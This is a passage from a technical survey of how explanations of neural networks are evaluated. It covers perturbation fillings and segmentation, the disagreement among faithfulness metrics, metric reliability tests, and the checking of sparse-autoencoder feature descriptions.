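Sokol and Flach varied both the number of segments and the filling colour to test how hiding parts of an image changes a model's prediction. They divided 100 ImageNet photographs into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 superpixels and hid more and more of them, using 20 random patterns at each step. They filled the hidden segments in eight ways: six fixed colours from black to pink, a random colour for each segment, and the segment's own mean colour, which is LIME's default. At each step they measured the average squared change in the probability that Inception v3 assigned to its original top class.

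The fixed and random colours had similar effects at every number of segments. The mean colour changed the prediction less than any of them, and the difference grew as the segments got smaller.

To see why, suppose the brightness of a row of eight pixels rises steadily from 0 to 7, and we hide all of them. The table gives the average squared change in brightness.

| Segments | Filled with each segment's mean | Filled with black |
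|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 17.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 17.5 |

Replacing a segment with its mean hides less when the segment is small, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. With one pixel per segment, the replacement is identical to the original picture. Changing the extractor from 5 segments to 40 therefore also weakens the hiding step, so it would be a mistake to attribute any resulting loss of quality to the finer units.

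Sokol and Flach advise against the mean colour for this reason. Their measurements support the advice only in part, because they show that mean-colour filling often hides too little but not that pink hides the right amount. A large change in the prediction doesn't mean that a filling removes information cleanly, and a photograph with pink patches is unlike anything the network saw in training.

### Floods, time series and blurred photographs

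*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) separately varies the image patches that are replaced and the values that fill them, using a network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images. With the filling fixed, large patches gave a narrow river and its banks a single score, so their effects couldn't be told apart. With the patches fixed at 32 by 32 pixels, changing the filling could reverse the explanation. In scenes with wide rivers, filling patches with the average value of dry land made the water count for the prediction and the land against it, while shuffling the pixels inside each patch did the opposite.

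Each map can be correct for what it measures. Filling a stretch of river with land values removes the evidence for water, while shuffling the river pixels leaves them as dark as water. A third filling, the lowest value in the image, resembles water, so it gave land high scores. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer and colleagues, 2025) describes the same danger for tests of explanations. If a classifier associates zero with one class, replacing important values with zero may strengthen a prediction of that class.

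Schlegel and Hänsch also tested faithfulness by turning the top-ranked water into land and the top-ranked land into water. Maps that ranked water first did best, but the scoring favored them. The score was the overlap between predicted and real water, so erasing the water was bound to lower it, and a map that only outlined the water would have done well too. Schlegel and Hänsch suspect that the good scores for shuffling may be a coincidence.

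In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) kept SHAP fixed and compared eight ways of dividing time series into segments, or runs of consecutive measurements, on five datasets and four classifiers. Dividing the series into equal lengths usually worked as well as or better than the more elaborate algorithms. They also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the algorithm, but the results they present compare algorithms and don't vary the number separately.

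One of their improvements divides each segment's score equally among its measurements. Like per-pixel attribution, this is done after the scores are calculated. Suppose SHAP gives 0.5 to a segment of 100 measurements and 0.2 to a segment of 10. If every measurement gets its segment's full score, the test removes the long segment first. If the scores are divided, each measurement gets 0.005 in the long segment and 0.02 in the short one, so the test removes the short segment first. Dividing the scores raised the faithfulness scores in most cases where the segment lengths were uneven, and made practically no difference where they were equal.

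The test itself also affected which settings looked best. On one dataset of hand movements, one faithfulness score preferred explanations that used an average series as SHAP's baseline, while another preferred a baseline of zeros. On a dataset of starlight, the preferred baseline changed with the values that the test used to replace measurements. (Papadeas and colleagues left out the noisy training that one of their scores was designed for, which may have made it less reliable.)

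Two studies give weaker evidence. *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) used SHAP throughout and grouped the events in a business process in three ways. Grouping events into meaningful stretches reduced faithfulness somewhat compared with scoring single events, but the test used a different cut-off for each grouping, so the grouping wasn't the only thing that changed. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) varied only the background data that supply values for missing features. Its own method, which groups related features and time points, gave consistently similar attributions, while ordinary Kernel SHAP's attributions changed the most. That comparison used one test sample per dataset.

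Kleinlein and colleagues held the superpixels and the linear model fixed and scored stability instead of faithfulness. They compared explanations for clear photographs with explanations for blurred, noisy or low-contrast copies, while varying how they altered the hidden segments and how they measured each sample's closeness to the image being explained. With LIME's usual distance, altering segments in the same way as the copy (blurring them for blurred copies, for example) made the explanations at least as similar as the default alteration did. With a distance based on human vision, this advantage disappeared. The best way to alter a segment depended on the distance measure, so interactions between parts of the pipeline are not limited to SRG. However, their similarity measure isn't scaled to the size of the attributions, so a gentle alteration could look stable only because it produces small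 coefficients.

### The design of a fair comparison

A fair comparison of two calculations must use the same model, inputs and number of model runs for both. The number of runs is easy to overlook, but going from 50 random samples to several thousand raised PDA and RISE by 9.6 points and LIME by 19, more than any change of segmentation did. The test should also hide the same share of each input at every step and fill the hidden parts the same way, whatever units the explanation uses.

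When two parts of the pipeline interact, the result of changing only one may hold only for the chosen setting of the other. For example, comparing SHAP and PDA under entropic sampling alone would have shown a large advantage for SHAP. The evidence suggests that researchers should vary these pairs together: the calculation and the sampling, the number of segments and the filling, and the explanation's baseline and the values the test inserts.

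The number of pipelines multiplies with each part that varies. Pihlgren and Främling's options give 34 combinations of sampling, sample size and calculation. Three combinations of segmentation and smoothing and three networks bring the total to 306 pipelines, and their evaluation took close to a billion model runs. Adding Sokol and Flach's six segment counts and eight fillings would raise the total to 14,688. It takes fewer runs to pick one suspicious pair of parts, build the four pipelines that $\Delta$ requires, and compute $\Delta$ separately for each image. The variation between images then shows whether an average $\Delta$ of, say, 0.7 is more than chance.

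Most of the evidence on segmentation and smoothing also rests on one faithfulness score. Pihlgren and Främling used only SRG and filled the hidden pixels with the image's mean colour, which is close to the colour their explanations use. Changing the test reversed which baseline was preferred for time series, so SLIC's advantage needs to be confirmed with a different fill and a different score. Pihlgren and Främling add that nobody knows whether a higher SRG makes a map more useful to people.

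Some methods have parts that experimenters can't change independently. The original RISE shifts its grid by a few pixels for each sample, so that the same pixels aren't always at the centre of a segment. RISE can handle this because it can score pixels directly, but the other calculations need fixed segments, so Pihlgren and Främling left the shifting out and did not test RISE in its original form. CIU can explain a named group of segments as a whole, but SRG can't score that explanation because it needs a number for each feature. In a class activation map, the cells of the network's last convolutional layer are both the units and the source of the scores. Replacing those cells with superpixels would change the rest of the method, so experiments can only compare it as a whole pipeline.

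## Whether the metrics agree and can be trusted to rank methods

A different metric might have ranked Pihlgren and Främling's 306 pipelines differently. In a small example from *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) trained a network to read handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, explained its outputs with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, and scored the explanations for faithfulness. The plain gradient ranked first of the three on one metric and last on another.

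### LATEC: 17 methods and 20 metrics

Klein and colleagues built a benchmark called LATEC to measure how common such conflicts are. It has 11 metrics for faithfulness, six for stability and three for simplicity. The inputs are ordinary images, three-dimensional medical volumes and point clouds, which are sets of points in space that outline an object. Each kind of input has three datasets and three models, including one transformer.

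Three of the 17 explanation methods use a transformer's attention weights (the numbers that set how much each part of the input influences the others), so they work only on transformers. The point-cloud results also leave out the three class-activation methods. This leaves 135 combinations of dataset, model and method for images, 135 for volumes and 108 for point clouds, or 378 in total. With 20 metrics, that makes the 7,560 combinations that Klein and colleagues report. They published 378,000 scores, or 50 per combination.

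The raw scores have no common unit, and some are badly skewed, so LATEC converts them into ranks. For each metric, it standardises the scores and takes the median for every pairing of dataset and model. It then averages the medians over all pairings for one kind of input and ranks the methods. A method's overall result is its mean rank across the metrics and the standard deviation of those ranks, which shows how much the metrics disagree.

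Klein and colleagues conclude that no method leads on everything, but that Expected Gradients is consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability. Their tables support this for images, where its mean rank out of 17 methods is 4.2 for stability, the best of any method, and between 5 and 6 for faithfulness. DeepLIFT SHAP, a related method, does slightly better on faithfulness, at 4.8. On point clouds, however, Expected Gradients has a mean rank out of 14 methods of 8.0 for faithfulness and 7.5 for stability. Random ranking would give 7.5, so "consistently" seems too strong.

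In the volume results, three of the 11 faithfulness metrics produce identical rankings of the 17 methods, mostly in the order the paper lists them. Tied or missing scores could cause this, so the three metrics may add no information. Without them, Expected Gradients rises from fourth to second for faithfulness.

A mean rank can also hide disagreement among metrics. On point clouds, five faithfulness metrics rank raw attention in the top three, and the other six rank it 11th or lower. Its ranks have a mean of 8.0, the same as for Expected Gradients, and a standard deviation of 5.4, compared with about 4.0 for ranks drawn at random. On images, sufficiency ranks layer-wise relevance propagation first and its attention-based variant last, but ROAD ranks the variant first and the original 16th.

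Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics' ranks for each method varied significantly less than random ranks would. On images, they did in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, but in only about 27 per cent of cases for four other methods, including input times gradient.

Even 27 per cent may overstate how well the metrics agree. With the significance threshold that Klein and colleagues chose, random ranks would pass about 10 per cent of the time. The 27 per cent is also an average over 20 metrics, including three simplicity metrics that agree almost perfectly. If those three always passed, they would account for 15 of the 27 points, and the other 17 metrics would pass in only about 14 per cent of cases. But a failed test doesn't prove disagreement, because six or 11 ranks are very few for estimating a variance.

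Rankings were consistent across datasets and mostly consistent across models, but not across kinds of input. LIME has the best mean faithfulness rank on point clouds (5.2) and one of the worst on images (14.7). Klein and colleagues advise against using it on high-dimensional inputs. That advice may be too broad, since they ran LIME with very few samples, and Pihlgren and Främling found that more samples can greatly raise its score.

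### Three exact scores, three different winners

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega argue that much of this disagreement comes from metrics measuring different things. They show that eight faithfulness metrics fit one formula with three parts. For an explanation $e$ of the input $x$, and a model whose output is $s$,

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

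Here $\nu$ determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, $\ell$ assesses the model's response to each comparison $\omega$, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into one number. The table lists $\nu$, $\ell$ and $\mathcal{A}$ for five of the metrics.

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random disturbances of the input | Squared gap between the predicted and actual change | Mean |
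| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features moved to a baseline | Actual drop, paired with the set's total attribution | Correlation |
| Pixel flipping | Inputs with more and more top features altered | Drop in output | Mean |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the selected features | Drop in output | Single value |
| Sufficiency | The selected features alone | Output that remains, compared with the original | Single value |

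ROAR does not fit the formula, because it trains a new model instead of testing a fixed one.

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the metrics rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent, using a single model with four binary features.

With every feature on, the model's output is 20. Turning off feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it to 8, 17, 18 or 19, respectively. The output is 1 with only features 1 and 2 on, 7 with only 2 and 3, 6 with only 3 and 4, and 5 with only 1 and 4. The table scores three attributions. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only each attribution's top two features.

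| Attributions to features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on a different metric. The first gives the exact drop in output from turning off each feature by itself, which is what this version of infidelity measures, so it scores perfectly on infidelity, but it scores worst on the other two metrics. The second selects the pair of features that keeps the output highest when all the others are off. The third selects the pair whose removal lowers the output most, to 1.

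These scores are exact, so more samples would not reconcile them. Other conflicts come from measurement error. For example, a program that estimates faithfulness correlation from 50 random sets of features may rank two explanations differently from one that uses 50,000, which estimates the same quantity more precisely. One practical way to tell the two kinds of conflict apart is to increase the number of samples and see whether the rankings converge.

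Disagreements about the baseline are harder to classify. If a grey patch is a rough substitute for "no information", changing the shade of grey changes how well the test approximates its target. But if the aim is to explain why the output differs from the output for a particular reference, the choice of reference is part of what the test measures. Shanklin and colleagues allow that such choices can affect either how well a test approximates its target or what it measures, depending on the setting.

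Shanklin and colleagues also consider a deeper disagreement about what makes an explanation accurate. One person might require it to match the steps inside the network, while another cares only about how the output responds to changes. The researchers think this isn't the main source of conflict, because all eight metrics measure accuracy using the model's outputs. This argument is less convincing because their formula allows only metrics that do so, though they do limit their conclusion to metrics of this type.

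The choice of metric can have practical effects even when nobody is ranking methods. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) had language models explain their answers in words, then used the explanations that scored as most faithful as worked examples in later prompts. Two faithfulness metrics disagreed substantially, so the choice of metric affected which examples were used and how much they helped. Selecting by faithfulness helped slightly on average but could also reduce accuracy. These results can't show which metric is right, because an unfaithful explanation might still help a model answer the next question.

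### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues think that what an explanation is used for can help decide between metrics, and they test this on credit decisions. In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values. Their procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history. It then takes the difference in predicted risk between the applicant and an approved reference applicant, and divides it among the factors. The notice to the applicant lists the factors with the largest shares.

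The first open choice is the reference applicant. Three considerations favour one near the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, one method in the official guidance compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score, and a reference near the threshold shows applicants how far they fell short of qualifying. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile on every measure.

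The second choice, how to treat factors that act together, is harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 points of risk but add none separately, while late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the 4 points equally between the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

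Choosing reasons by comprehensiveness would give a different pair, credit use and late payments, because correcting both removes 7 points, compared with 5.5 for the two reasons in the Shapley notice. But scoring each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would fail in the opposite case, where either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting just one would change nothing, so neither would appear to matter.

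Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a rule that covers both cases. The law requires accurate reasons but does not specify how to divide a joint effect. Their analysis does at least show that there is a choice, which a single faithfulness score would not.

### Testing the metrics

Psychologists face a similar problem when they test for traits they cannot observe directly. They distinguish validity (measuring the intended thing) from reliability (giving consistent results). A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Checking the validity of a faithfulness metric would require correct explanations to compare against, but checking its reliability does not.

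Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied three reliability tests from psychology to one network that classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with 86 per cent accuracy. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, which does not use the network, on all 10,000 test images.

Their first test asks whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha,

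$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, for a version of pixel flipping that removed the most important pixels first and replaced them with the average colour. Replacing them with random colours lowered it to 0.22.

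The edge detector accounts for part of the 0.48. Pixel flipping in this order consistently ranked it low, which made the rankings look more alike. Without the detector, alpha fell to 0.37. Reports of alpha should therefore list the methods ranked, since adding an obviously bad one can make a metric look more reliable.

A low alpha matters most when judging a single explanation and less when comparing averages. If one method beat another on 55 per cent of 10,000 images, the result on any one image would be hard to predict, but the overall lead would be ten times its standard error. Tomsett and colleagues found that the average scores were precise.

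Metrics can rank methods differently even when their average scores are precise. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most important pixels first, either input times gradient or a version of SHAP ranked highest, depending on the replacement colour. When they removed the least important pixels first, the edge detector ranked in the top two and input times gradient ranked last.

They suggest two reasons. The edge detector gives low importance to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas removes little information. Input times gradient and SHAP also give some pixels negative values, meaning evidence against the class, and the second order removes these pixels first. If the method is faithful, removing them should raise the class probability, but the network was already more than 99 per cent confident on 59 per cent of the images, so the probability could hardly rise. On the 1,600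 images where confidence was 80 per cent or lower, both methods did better than random.

The second test checks whether a metric's scores for different attribution methods rise and fall together from image to image. The average correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.67. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later adopted both tests. But a high correlation is not necessarily a good sign, because the model quickly stops recognizing the class in some images whichever pixels are missing. This moves every method's score in the same direction, regardless of how good the explanations are.

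The third test compares different metrics on the same attribution method. Scores from the two removal orders had correlations between 0.11 and 0.77, but these positive values may indicate disagreement. Both scores measure the average drop in output, and a large drop is good in the first order but bad in the second, so the correlation should be negative if the two metrics are consistent. Tomsett and colleagues do not mention reversing the sign of either score. If they did not, images with good scores in one order tended to have bad scores in the other, perhaps again because some images are more fragile.

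Tomsett and colleagues tested only one model and one task, so they claim only that metrics can be unreliable. They recommend that others run the same tests on their own models before trusting a metric.

Another approach is to check whether a metric ranks bad explanations below good ones. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Chan and colleagues compared metrics by how often they scored faithful explanations above random ones. Wang and Wang found that pixel flipping failed this kind of test, ranking random pixels above Grad-CAM. Passing it shows only a little, though, because an edge detector also ignores the model but produces tidy maps, and one of Tomsett and colleagues' metrics ranked it near the top. A useful test should therefore include both random maps and edge detectors.

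MetaQuantus, a framework by Hedström and colleagues, tests metrics without deciding in advance which explanations are faithful. They argue that nobody can verify an explanation or, therefore, a score computed from it. So they disturb only the input or the model's weights, because they can check the effect of those changes by running the model.

A good metric's results should stay much the same after a minor disturbance, which leaves the predicted class unchanged, and change clearly after a disruptive one, such as randomisation. A metric that always returned 0.5 would meet only the first of these conditions, and a random number generator would meet only the second.

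Some metrics could meet both conditions and still measure the wrong thing. One example is the share of an attribution that falls inside a box around the object. A little noise would hardly affect this share, and randomising the network would often change it, but a faithful attribution may fall outside the box. Hedström and colleagues accept this limit because they claim to test only reliability, not validity.

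### Benchmarks with planted answers

To test validity, researchers have built datasets in which they know which parts of the input should matter. In CLEVR-XAI, a network answers questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The designers know which objects each question refers to, so they can check whether the attribution falls on those objects. FunnyBirds, the dataset of synthetic birds, allows similar control over body parts.

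The main objection is that designers control the data but not what the network learns from it. Suppose every bird of one species has a red beak and webbed feet. The planted answer might include both, but a network could identify the species from the beak alone. A faithful explanation would then highlight only the beak and score lower for missing the feet. Hedström and colleagues argue more generally that correct labels for explanations require perfect knowledge of the model.

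Wang and Wang demonstrate the problem with a simple linear classifier for handwritten digits. They used the Pointing Game, which counts how often the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside a box around the object. They then changed the classifier so that the top-left corner contributed most to the score of every class. Its accuracy stayed at 79.51 per cent, but the Pointing Game result fell from 100 per cent to 0, although the explanations were exactly right both times.

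This example depends partly on which output the explanation is about. The change added the same amount to every class score, so it never affected which class won. An explanation of why the classifier scored "7" higher than "1" would be the same before and after the change, because the corner's contribution cancels out in the difference between the two scores.

A second experiment by Wang and Wang avoids this complication. They imperceptibly altered photographs until an untrained VGG-16 network classified 99.956 per cent of them correctly. A trained network reached 72.23 per cent on the original photographs. Someone who looked only at the accuracy and the pictures would expect the untrained network to be responding to the objects. Grad-CAM highlighted the objects for the trained network but not for the untrained one. A benchmark that scores explanations by whether they highlight the objects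 would count the untrained network's explanation as a failure, even though it may be correct.

Designers can reduce the risk by checking that the network uses the planted features. With synthetic birds, for instance, they can remove each part and record the change in output. But comprehensiveness and pixel flipping use the same kind of test, so this check requires the same choices about comparisons.

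Tomsett and colleagues tried generating images by rule so that each image would have a correct attribution map. This worked only with very simple models, and the results were a poor guide to what happened with more complex models and data.

### Choosing the settings after seeing the scores

No one can say which settings of a metric are correct, so a researcher can try several and report the most convenient. *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, by Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, tests how much this can affect the results. It scores layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), saliency maps and Kernel SHAP by the area under the pixel-flipping curve, where lower is better. The paper uses 18 combinations of settings, all based on common practice. They combine three sizes for the group of pixels removed at each step, three ways of replacing those pixels, and attributions with or without normalisation.

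On handwritten digits, changing the replacement from random noise to blurring moved LRP from last place to first. LRP scored 25.19 with noise and 19.31 with blurring, while saliency scored 20.23 with noise and 22.96 with blurring.

They then searched for the settings that most favoured each method in turn. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, any of the three could win.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
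|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

In the second row, LRP ranks first even though its score is about twice as bad as at the start. A paper that reported only the ranking would not show this.

In eight cases across four datasets, the search favoured a method that was not already first, and it moved that method into first place in three of them. On ImageNet, saliency stayed first whichever method the search favoured. These results probably understate the danger, because the search compared the favoured method's score with the sum of the others' scores instead of directly trying to put that method first. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the search failed to put Kernel SHAP first, even though the published average ranks imply that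 Kernel SHAP came first in at least a third of the 18 combinations.

This can happen without any intent to manipulate. Suppose three methods are equally good and the winner under each combination of settings is random. The chance that a particular method never wins in 18 combinations is $(2/3)^{18}$, or less than 0.1 per cent. Real settings are related to one another, so the true chance is higher, but a researcher who tries settings until a new method "works" will often succeed.

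As a defence, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which averages each method's rank over all the allowed settings. Across the four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41, where 0 is best. Saliency had come first on three of the four datasets with the starting settings, so those settings were misleading about how it usually performs.

This defence takes a lot of computation, and it still leaves some room for manipulation, because someone has to choose which settings to allow. The result also depends on which methods are compared. Suppose A beats B under one setting and B beats A under another, so they tie. Now add a method C that ranks between A and B under the first setting and last under the second. A then ranks first and second, while B ranks third and first, so A has the better mean rank although neither A nor B has changed. LATEC's mean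 ranks have the same weakness.

Publishing the scores for every setting would let readers check for such effects. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest an open database of results. Choosing the settings before seeing any scores would also help, if the researcher records the choice where others can check it.

A developer can also optimise the explanation for a fixed metric. Shanklin and colleagues mention DeepFaith, which trains an explainer using ten metrics at once. This is a sensible way to build a better explainer if those metrics capture what a user needs. But good scores on the same ten metrics would be weak evidence of quality, because the explainer was trained to achieve them.

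Keeping one metric out of the training would be a fairer test, but only if it differs enough from the others. Comprehensiveness and pixel flipping both reward a large drop when the top features are removed, so an explainer trained on one would probably do well on the other. Sufficiency would be a harder test, because it keeps the top features and removes everything else.

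## Learned features: concept dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

Most of the feature extractors described so far divide the input into superpixels, ranges or stretches of a time series. Researchers can instead train an extractor on the network's internal activations, so that the units of the explanation come from the network itself. Such an extractor is harder to judge because its features, unlike superpixels, can't be seen directly in the input. Each learned feature is a direction in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and someone has to work out what it stands for before using it in an explanation.

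### Concepts as a dictionary

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) divide concept-based explanation of image classifiers into two steps, extracting the concepts and estimating how important each one is, and score each step separately. This is similar to how Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez divide explanations in general.

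The classifier is $f(x) = g(h(x))$, where $h$ turns an image into activations and $g$ turns the activations into a class score. Let $A$ hold the activations for many images of one class, one image per row. The extraction step looks for a small set of concept directions $V$ and a table $U$, which records how strongly each concept is present in each image, such that

$$A \approx U V^\top$$

This is dictionary learning, with $V$ as the dictionary. Methods differ in their constraints. K-means allows one concept per image. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be perpendicular. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) rules out negative numbers, so concepts can only add to one another.

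Fel and colleagues scored the three methods on the penultimate layers of three networks, using 16,000 images from each of ten ImageNet classes. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

| Score | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (low is good) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Sparsity (high is good) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Change in concepts between subsets of the images (low is good) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
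| Gap between the real and reconstructed distributions (low is good) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from the nearest real activation (low is good) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

PCA reconstructs best, as a theorem guarantees, but it finds quite different concepts when the images change. K-means is the sparsest and most stable, but it can't describe an image that contains two concepts. Fel and colleagues choose NMF as a compromise, partly because earlier studies with people found its concepts easy to interpret. On this network NMF scores better than K-means only on reconstruction, so someone who cares more about stability could reasonably pick K-means.

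None of the five scores uses the class score, so a concept can matter for reconstruction but not for the prediction. Grass may help to describe the activations for photographs of St Bernards without helping the network recognise the breed. Estimating importance is therefore a separate step, which Fel and colleagues treat as ordinary feature attribution with concepts in place of pixels. They feed the reconstruction $uV^\top$ into $g$ and estimate how the output depends on each entry of $u$. Integrated gradients, occlusion and the other familiar methods all still apply, as do deletion and insertion curves, which set concepts to zero instead of pixels.

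In the penultimate layer they can prove which methods are best. The class score there is just a weighted sum of the activations, so it is also a weighted sum of the concepts:

$$y = b + \sum_i u_i c_i$$

where $c_i$ is the effect of one unit of concept $i$. Suppose $b = 0$, $u = (0.5, 4)$ and $c = (3, 1)$. The concepts contribute 1.5 and 4, which add up to 5.5. Deleting the second concept first lowers the score to 1.5, while deleting the first lowers it only to 4. Input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all rank concepts by $u_i c_i$, so all four get the best possible deletion and insertion scores. The plain gradient ranks by $c_i$ alone and picks the wrong concept here.

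The proof works for any dictionary, so these four methods rank highest whichever extractor supplies the concepts. One can choose the extractor and the explainability method separately here because no interactions remain after the penultimate layer. The guarantee doesn't extend to earlier layers, and it depends on zero being the right baseline.

The importance scores also test the reconstruction $uV^\top$, not the original activations. With NMF on ResNet-50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.57, so the reconstruction was missing much of what the network computed. An importance method can rank the concepts in the dictionary perfectly even when the dictionary lacks the feature that decided the prediction, which is a good reason to report both sets of scores.

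### From an activation to a described feature

Fel and colleagues list the sparse autoencoder as a fourth kind of dictionary but leave it out of this comparison. Sparse autoencoders have become a popular way to extract features from language models, where single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction and using only a few features at a time.

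Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes feature activations $z$ and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In the simplest version, $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

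$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the second term keeps most features at zero. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, their autoencoders turn 2,304 numbers into 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 are typically active at once. Nothing in the training objective mentions meaning, so the features arrive without names.

A second model names the features. Korznikov and colleagues pick 200 features at random and give GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that activate each feature most strongly. It writes a short description of the feature, such as "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines". Another copy of GPT-4o-mini is then given the description and 100 new texts, 50 that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't, and predicts which ones activate it. The description's score is the share of correct predictions.

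If the scorer correctly identifies 45 of the 50 activating texts and wrongly picks 6 of the 50 random texts, it is right on $45 + 44 = 89$ texts and the score is 0.89. This looks better than it would in ordinary use because half of the test texts activate the feature. If only one text in a thousand did, the same error rates would mean that fewer than 1 per cent of the texts the scorer picks activate the feature. A description that is too broad also lowers the score only slightly. "Anything about time" would wrongly match a few of the 50 random texts, but most would probably be about something else.

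A low description score could come from an incoherent feature, a badly written description or an unreliable scorer. The table lists the common scores and which of these three affect each one.

| Score | What it measures | Parts that affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction recovers | Autoencoder |
| Sparse probing | How accurately a classifier detects a labelled concept from one or a few features | Autoencoder, selection of features, classifier |
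| Causal editing | Whether swapping features changes one fact and leaves others alone | Autoencoder, selection of features |
| Description score | How well a description predicts when the feature is active | Autoencoder, describing model, scoring model |

Causal editing uses a test called RAVEL, in which a program learns which feature values to copy from "Tokyo" into "Paris" so that the language model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. Of the four scores, only this one tests whether the features affect the model's output.

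A feature's description doesn't fit neatly into either half of Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's division between feature extractor and explainability method. It makes a claim about the feature, as an explainability method does, but it is also needed to make the units readable, which is supposed to be the extractor's job. It seems best to treat the description as a third part and test it separately.

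### Random models and random dictionaries

Adebayo and colleagues had randomised the weights of image networks to see whether heat maps changed. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to description scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on randomised versions of the same models. For some versions, they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors that first represent each word or piece of a word). For another, they used the weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every embedding.

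A Llama model with 70 billion parameters generated descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder. It then predicted whether the marked words in a text activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored more clearly below the trained ones.

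The descriptions of the random models' features may well be correct. A random network that gives "deadline" the same starting vector every time can preserve information about that word, and an autoencoder can then find a feature that responds to it. "The word 'deadline'" would be an accurate description of that feature. The score only measures whether the description fits the feature, so we can't conclude from it that the model learned anything.

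Another measure in the same experiment did separate trained from random models. Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature's activity over different words, which is low for a feature that responds to only one or two. In the trained models, entropy rose from early to late layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, because the noise control also had it. The feature also needs a description that accounts for the varied words it responds to.

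Heap and colleagues also cite earlier evidence of separation. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders captured much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. The failure is therefore not universal, but it is most complete in the largest of the Pythia models, and people who use these scores usually want to understand large models.

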